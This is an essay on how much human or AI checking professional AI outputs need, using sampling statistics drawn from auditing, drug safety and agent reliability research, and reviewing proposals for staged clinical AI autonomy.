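A second human reviewer helps most if they work without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. If two people each catch 30% of errors independently, together they catch 51%. The gain shrinks if one relies on the other, as local counsel did in the sanction cases, or if the second sees only the cases the first questioned, as seems to have happened in Utah.

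In one form of breast screening, AI replaces one of the two radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* contrasts this arrangement with AI that advises a radiologist before they decide. When the AI works as a separate reader, the radiologist has no suggestion to copy. A professional working alone can get some of the same protection by writing down a provisional answer before looking at the AI's. Both methods mean doing the work twice, so they make most sense for high-stakes cases or a sample of cases.

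A second AI is much cheaper than a second person, but it often fails to notice when something is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers on 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. Fox works for Composo, an AI company. Across eight designs, the checkers rated the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Different wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation didn't produce usable detection of omissions.

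Performance improved when the researchers had the AI list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version did this in several steps and the other in a single request. The table applies both versions' detection and false alarm rates to 1,000 notes, assuming that 100 leave something out.

| Method | Omissions found | False alarms | Omissions still missed |
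|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps | About 25 | About 24 | About 75 |
| Single request | About 37 | About 56 | About 63 |

The AI checker still misses most omissions, and the researchers found that their detection thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial products. Human reviewers don't seem to have the same trouble with omissions in particular. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though doctors miss many of both. A clinic could use the AI checker mainly to find invented content and ask the doctor to concentrate on what is missing. Doctors could also use the method that helped the AI and note the few most important facts before they open the draft.

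## How much testing would justify dropping the check?

A lawyer who checks 59 random AI outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the tool gets less than 5% of its outputs wrong. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes almost 3,000 cases with no errors. Most rules that allow lighter review after a test give no such numbers, and neither do most recent proposals for gradually letting professional AI act alone.

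### What a clean test proves

An AI tool that gets 5% of cases wrong has a 95% chance of getting a random case right, so its chance of getting 59 right in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A worse tool has an even lower chance. Here, 95% confidence means that a tool with an error rate of 5% or more would pass the test less than one time in twenty.

To rule out an error rate of p or more, the number of clean cases n has to satisfy

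n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For low error rates, dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use this shortcut when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect.

Each error in the sample raises the number of cases needed.

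| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

In Utah's prescription pilot, 250 cases without an error in the first phase would rule out error rates above about 1.2%, and 1,250 over the first two phases would rule out rates above about 0.24%. But in the early results, doctors agreed with only 91% of the recommended renewals. Legion Health's AI is allowed up to four disagreements in its first 250 cases, and with four, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

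*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that also planned for 1,250 patients, the number its researchers considered feasible within two years. If none of those patients had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the risk was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems, so they added comparison groups. Utah could compare the AI's renewals with doctors' renewals, some of which are also mistakes.

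Testing takes many more cases when a tool's true error rate is close to the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) illustrates this with software that controls simulated robots. Ruling out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence takes about 45 trials without a failure, but far more if the software fails almost that often. A tool that errs 4% of the time would typically need about 1,300 cases to show that its error rate is below 5%. It makes sense to start with a small test and continue only while the tool can still pass.

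### The contract example in numbers

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 lets a lawyer rely on AI summaries of contracts after reading some of the contracts and finding their summaries accurate. The buyer's lawyer has 400 supply contracts, and a summary counts as wrong if it misses or misstates an exit clause. The table assumes that the lawyer picks contracts at random and notices every error in the ones they read.

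| Contracts read | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong summaries that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% | 101 of 390 |
| 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 26 of 360 |
| 40 | 1 | 11.3% | 41 of 360 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 9 of 300 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% | 14 of 300 |

The last column is a cautious upper limit. If the 40 summaries checked have no errors, the rest may have none either. But if the tool got 12 of the 400 summaries wrong, a random sample of 40 would miss all 12 about 28% of the time. In that case, a lawyer who followed the ABA's example would still have 12 wrong summaries.

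With one error in the 40, the lawyer's best guess is an error rate of 2.5%, or nine wrong summaries among the 360 unread contracts. If the error occurred because the tool misread a badly scanned page, the lawyer can read all the scanned contracts and test the others separately.

Sampling saves little work when the batch is small and few errors are acceptable. To be 95% confident that fewer than four of the 400 summaries are wrong, the lawyer would have to check 211 of them against the contracts and find no errors.

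### How auditors choose a tolerable error rate

Auditors decide what failure rate they will tolerate before they look at the sample. PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers tests of a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. An auditor who relies heavily on a control might tolerate failures in 5% of cases, and one who has other evidence might tolerate 10% or more. For a 5% limit, the standard treats no failures in 60 items as acceptable and two or more as probably unacceptable. Its example doesn't cover a single failure, but one in 60 leaves a true failure rate of up to 7.7% possible.

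Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large audit firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015). The firms' usual settings imply samples of 22 to 59 items when no failures are expected. If a failure turns up, two of the firms may double the sample and accept the control if they find no more. Another usually doesn't extend the sample, because it expects to find more failures. Doubling only slightly raises the chance of accepting a bad control. With a 59-item test, a control that fails 5% of the time would pass 5.6% of the time instead of 4.8%. A firm that kept adding items until the control passed would learn very little.

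Lawyers can't simply copy the auditors' 5%. A payment without the required approval is often correct anyway, so control failures usually outnumber the errors they cause. But a missed exit clause is already an error in the client's advice.

Two of the auditors' methods would work well for contracts, though. Auditors individually examine any item that is too important to leave to sampling, so the lawyer would read the main supplier's contract whatever the test showed. Auditors also know that a sample of recorded sales can't reveal an unrecorded one. Similarly, checking each statement in a summary against the contract wouldn't reveal a clause that the summary left out, so the lawyer should read each sampled contract first and then look for its exit clause in the summary.

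### When is a check worth making?

The right limit depends on what an error costs. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

The figures below are illustrative and assume a lawyer's time costs $360 an hour. The error rate for contracts is a cautious upper limit, based on 40 summaries without errors.

| | Contract summary | Court citation |
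|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 7.2% | 1% |
| Chance that the check catches an error | 80% | 95% |
| Average loss from an uncaught error | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss the check avoids | $115 | $190 |
| Cost of the check | $300 (50 minutes) | $30 (5 minutes) |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

On these figures, the lawyer should read only the remaining contracts where a missed clause could cost more than about $5,200. If the sample had contained one error, that threshold would fall to about $3,300. The lawyer can roughly sort the contracts by annual spending, without relying on the AI.

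A citation is worth checking unless the error rate is below about 0.16%, and it would take about 1,900 citations without an error to show that the rate is that low. The lowest rate of invented citations that Liu and colleagues measured in ChatGPT's drafts was 1.23%, nearly eight times that threshold, and it doesn't include real cases that the model misdescribed.

The loss should include harm to everyone affected. A firm that counts only its own fines and refunds will check too little, because the client bears most of the loss from a missed clause. The average loss is also a better guide for a firm with thousands of matters than for a patient who could be permanently injured by a single error.

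The result also depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. *READY or Not* (2026) tests whether AI agents are reliable enough to deploy if they can send some cases to people. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 setups sent every case to a person. If reviewers also change correct answers to wrong ones, as some doctors do, that harm counts against keeping the check.

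### What makes a clean test misleading

The formula assumes a random sample of the real work, which a spreadsheet can draw in seconds. A lawyer who reads the first 40 contracts in a folder may see only short standard forms. Five of the six audit firms let staff pick items haphazardly in tests of controls, although Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors may struggle to choose an unbiased sample this way.

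A vendor's test cases may also differ from the buyer's. Alon Bergman, a University of Pennsylvania researcher interviewed in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, draws this lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection. Bergman wants every health system to test such tools on its own patients. An advertised error rate of 0% is almost meaningless unless the buyer knows how many cases the vendor tested, how it chose them and what it counted as an error. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at near-zero failure rates reported by AI developers and found that one came from repeated attempts at a single task.

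Errors that occur together cause a similar problem. If the 40 contracts come from eight templates and the tool handles all contracts on a template the same way, the lawyer has in effect tested only eight cases. Eight cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 31%.

A test can easily miss rare but severe errors. If an AI makes a life-threatening mistake in one renewal per 1,000, a test on 250 patients has only a 22% chance of showing one. The test is weaker still for small groups. If 20 of the 250 patients take a blood thinner, finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above about 14%.

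Reviewers miss some errors, which makes the AI look more accurate than it is. In the study of AI-drafted patient messages, about a third of the doctors dealt adequately with each planted error. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, finding none in 250 cases would rule out only error rates above about 3.6%, compared with 1.2% if they caught every error. Reviewers may miss even more if they work for the company being tested or see the AI's answer before forming their own.

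A test also covers only the version tested. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that approval records describe a model as its developers validated it, not as it currently behaves. Firms can keep their test cases and rerun them after each update, but they must hide the cases from the vendor, which may otherwise tune the tool to pass. Occasional review of live cases detects changes slowly, and a single error doesn't show that an update has made the system worse. A clinic that checks 50 renewals a month has a 92% chance of seeing at least one error if the error rate is 5%, but also about a 40% chance if the rate is still 1%.

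Many systems release some answers and escalate the rest, so the test has to measure the error rate among the released answers. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 test cases, releases 500 and makes ten errors, all in the released answers. Its error rate is 1% overall but 2% among the answers that nobody checks. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method in which experts grade pilot answers and choose a release rule that keeps the error rate among released answers below a set limit. The method tests all the candidate rules together, because the best-scoring rule out of 20 may have scored well by chance.

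### How errors add up over many steps

If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting 20 steps right (0.99^20) and a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar pattern fits AI agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. An agent had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. Each agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step would have a half-life of 69 steps. Ord notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for other kinds of work.

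Later results suggest that assuming a constant failure rate is too optimistic. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster on longer tasks than independent errors would predict, and concludes that errors at different steps are correlated. But errors that cluster in a few bad runs leave more runs flawless, so the agent must also become more likely to fail as it goes on, perhaps because a small early slip misleads later steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also finds that the risk of failure rises during a task. It recommends measuring reliability on one's own tasks and planning for less than the constant-rate formula predicts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how errors build up over long runs as an open question, partly because existing benchmarks cover only episodes lasting minutes.

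For an agent to complete 20 steps without error 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 steps in a row without an error, or 299 complete runs. Testing complete runs is better because it also reveals mistakes that one step passes to the next. Human checks can also make errors less likely. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, having a person check the work after step 10 and correct every error raises the chance of a correct result from 82% to 90%.

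### Proposals for staged autonomy

Several recent proposals would give medical AI more freedom as evidence builds up. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) sets out three levels. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a report on a workshop of health and technology leaders, describes four levels for prescribing. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for states from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group. In April 2026, in the medical journal *JAMA*, Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a federal licence for autonomous clinical AI.

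| Proposal | Stages | Evidence needed to move up | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Flag problems; make recommendations that people review; act within narrow limits | Proof of safe and stable behaviour | None given |
| PHTI | Assist; recommend for approval; act while clinicians watch for danger signs; act alone | Review of past cases for assistants, live monitoring for systems that start treatment | None given |
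| Cicero Institute | Advise; act under supervision; act alone | Performance that matches or beats human benchmarks | "A defined number", which the state may set |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Pass exams; practise under supervision; hold a time-limited licence | At least the median human score on the US medical licensing exams, then adequate work in a clinic | "A set patient volume" |

None of the four specifies how many supervised cases are enough. Showing that an AI matches a human benchmark also takes more cases than the formula for a test with no errors suggests. If doctors and the AI both err 2% of the time, a test would need about 2,400 cases for the doctors and another 2,400 for the AI to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI's error rate is less than one percentage point higher.

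The PHTI workshop and the Cicero Institute's model bill are weakest on software updates. Workshop participants discussed validating a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, so that a company could change the underlying model without a full new submission. That would avoid repeating a trial for every version, but unless someone reruns the tests, the old model's results are weak evidence of how the new one performs. The bill requires companies to keep a record of every version for two years, but exempts components they can't access, such as other companies' language models. In many products, those components are the part most likely to cause an unexplained change. An earlier licensing proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues, summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, calls for rerunning updated tests every year. This is better, but a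 change could still go unnoticed for months.

One proposal for software agents does use the formula. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent perform a type of action unattended after people have approved it a set number of times without a problem. The default is ten, which rules out only error rates above about 26%. By the paper's own account, this default is 3 to 15 times too permissive. The system also never lets 13 types of action run unattended, however good the record. Professions could likewise always require a check on actions that nobody can undo.

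In law, Garfield.Law plans a less formal version of this, moving from checking everything to checking a sample. The firm's founder said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that it would switch once he was confident in the results, but neither he nor the regulator, the SRA, gave a number of claims or an error rate.

Clinicians are wary of the final stage. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, recruited through email lists. Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without sign-off for patients without complex conditions, and support for new prescriptions was 5% or less. Most would not allow autonomous prescribing unless the AI escalated low-confidence cases and its confidence scores matched how often it was right.

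Others think doctors' checks may already be doing harm. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a *JAMA* article that argues AI alone could outperform both doctors and doctors using AI. The article's authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Emanuel, who co-wrote the licensing proposal. If they are right about a particular task, the doctor's check makes results worse and there is no reason to keep it. Showing this would take a trial comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer on the same real patients, and a small trial could easily miss a rare error that only the reviewer would have caught.
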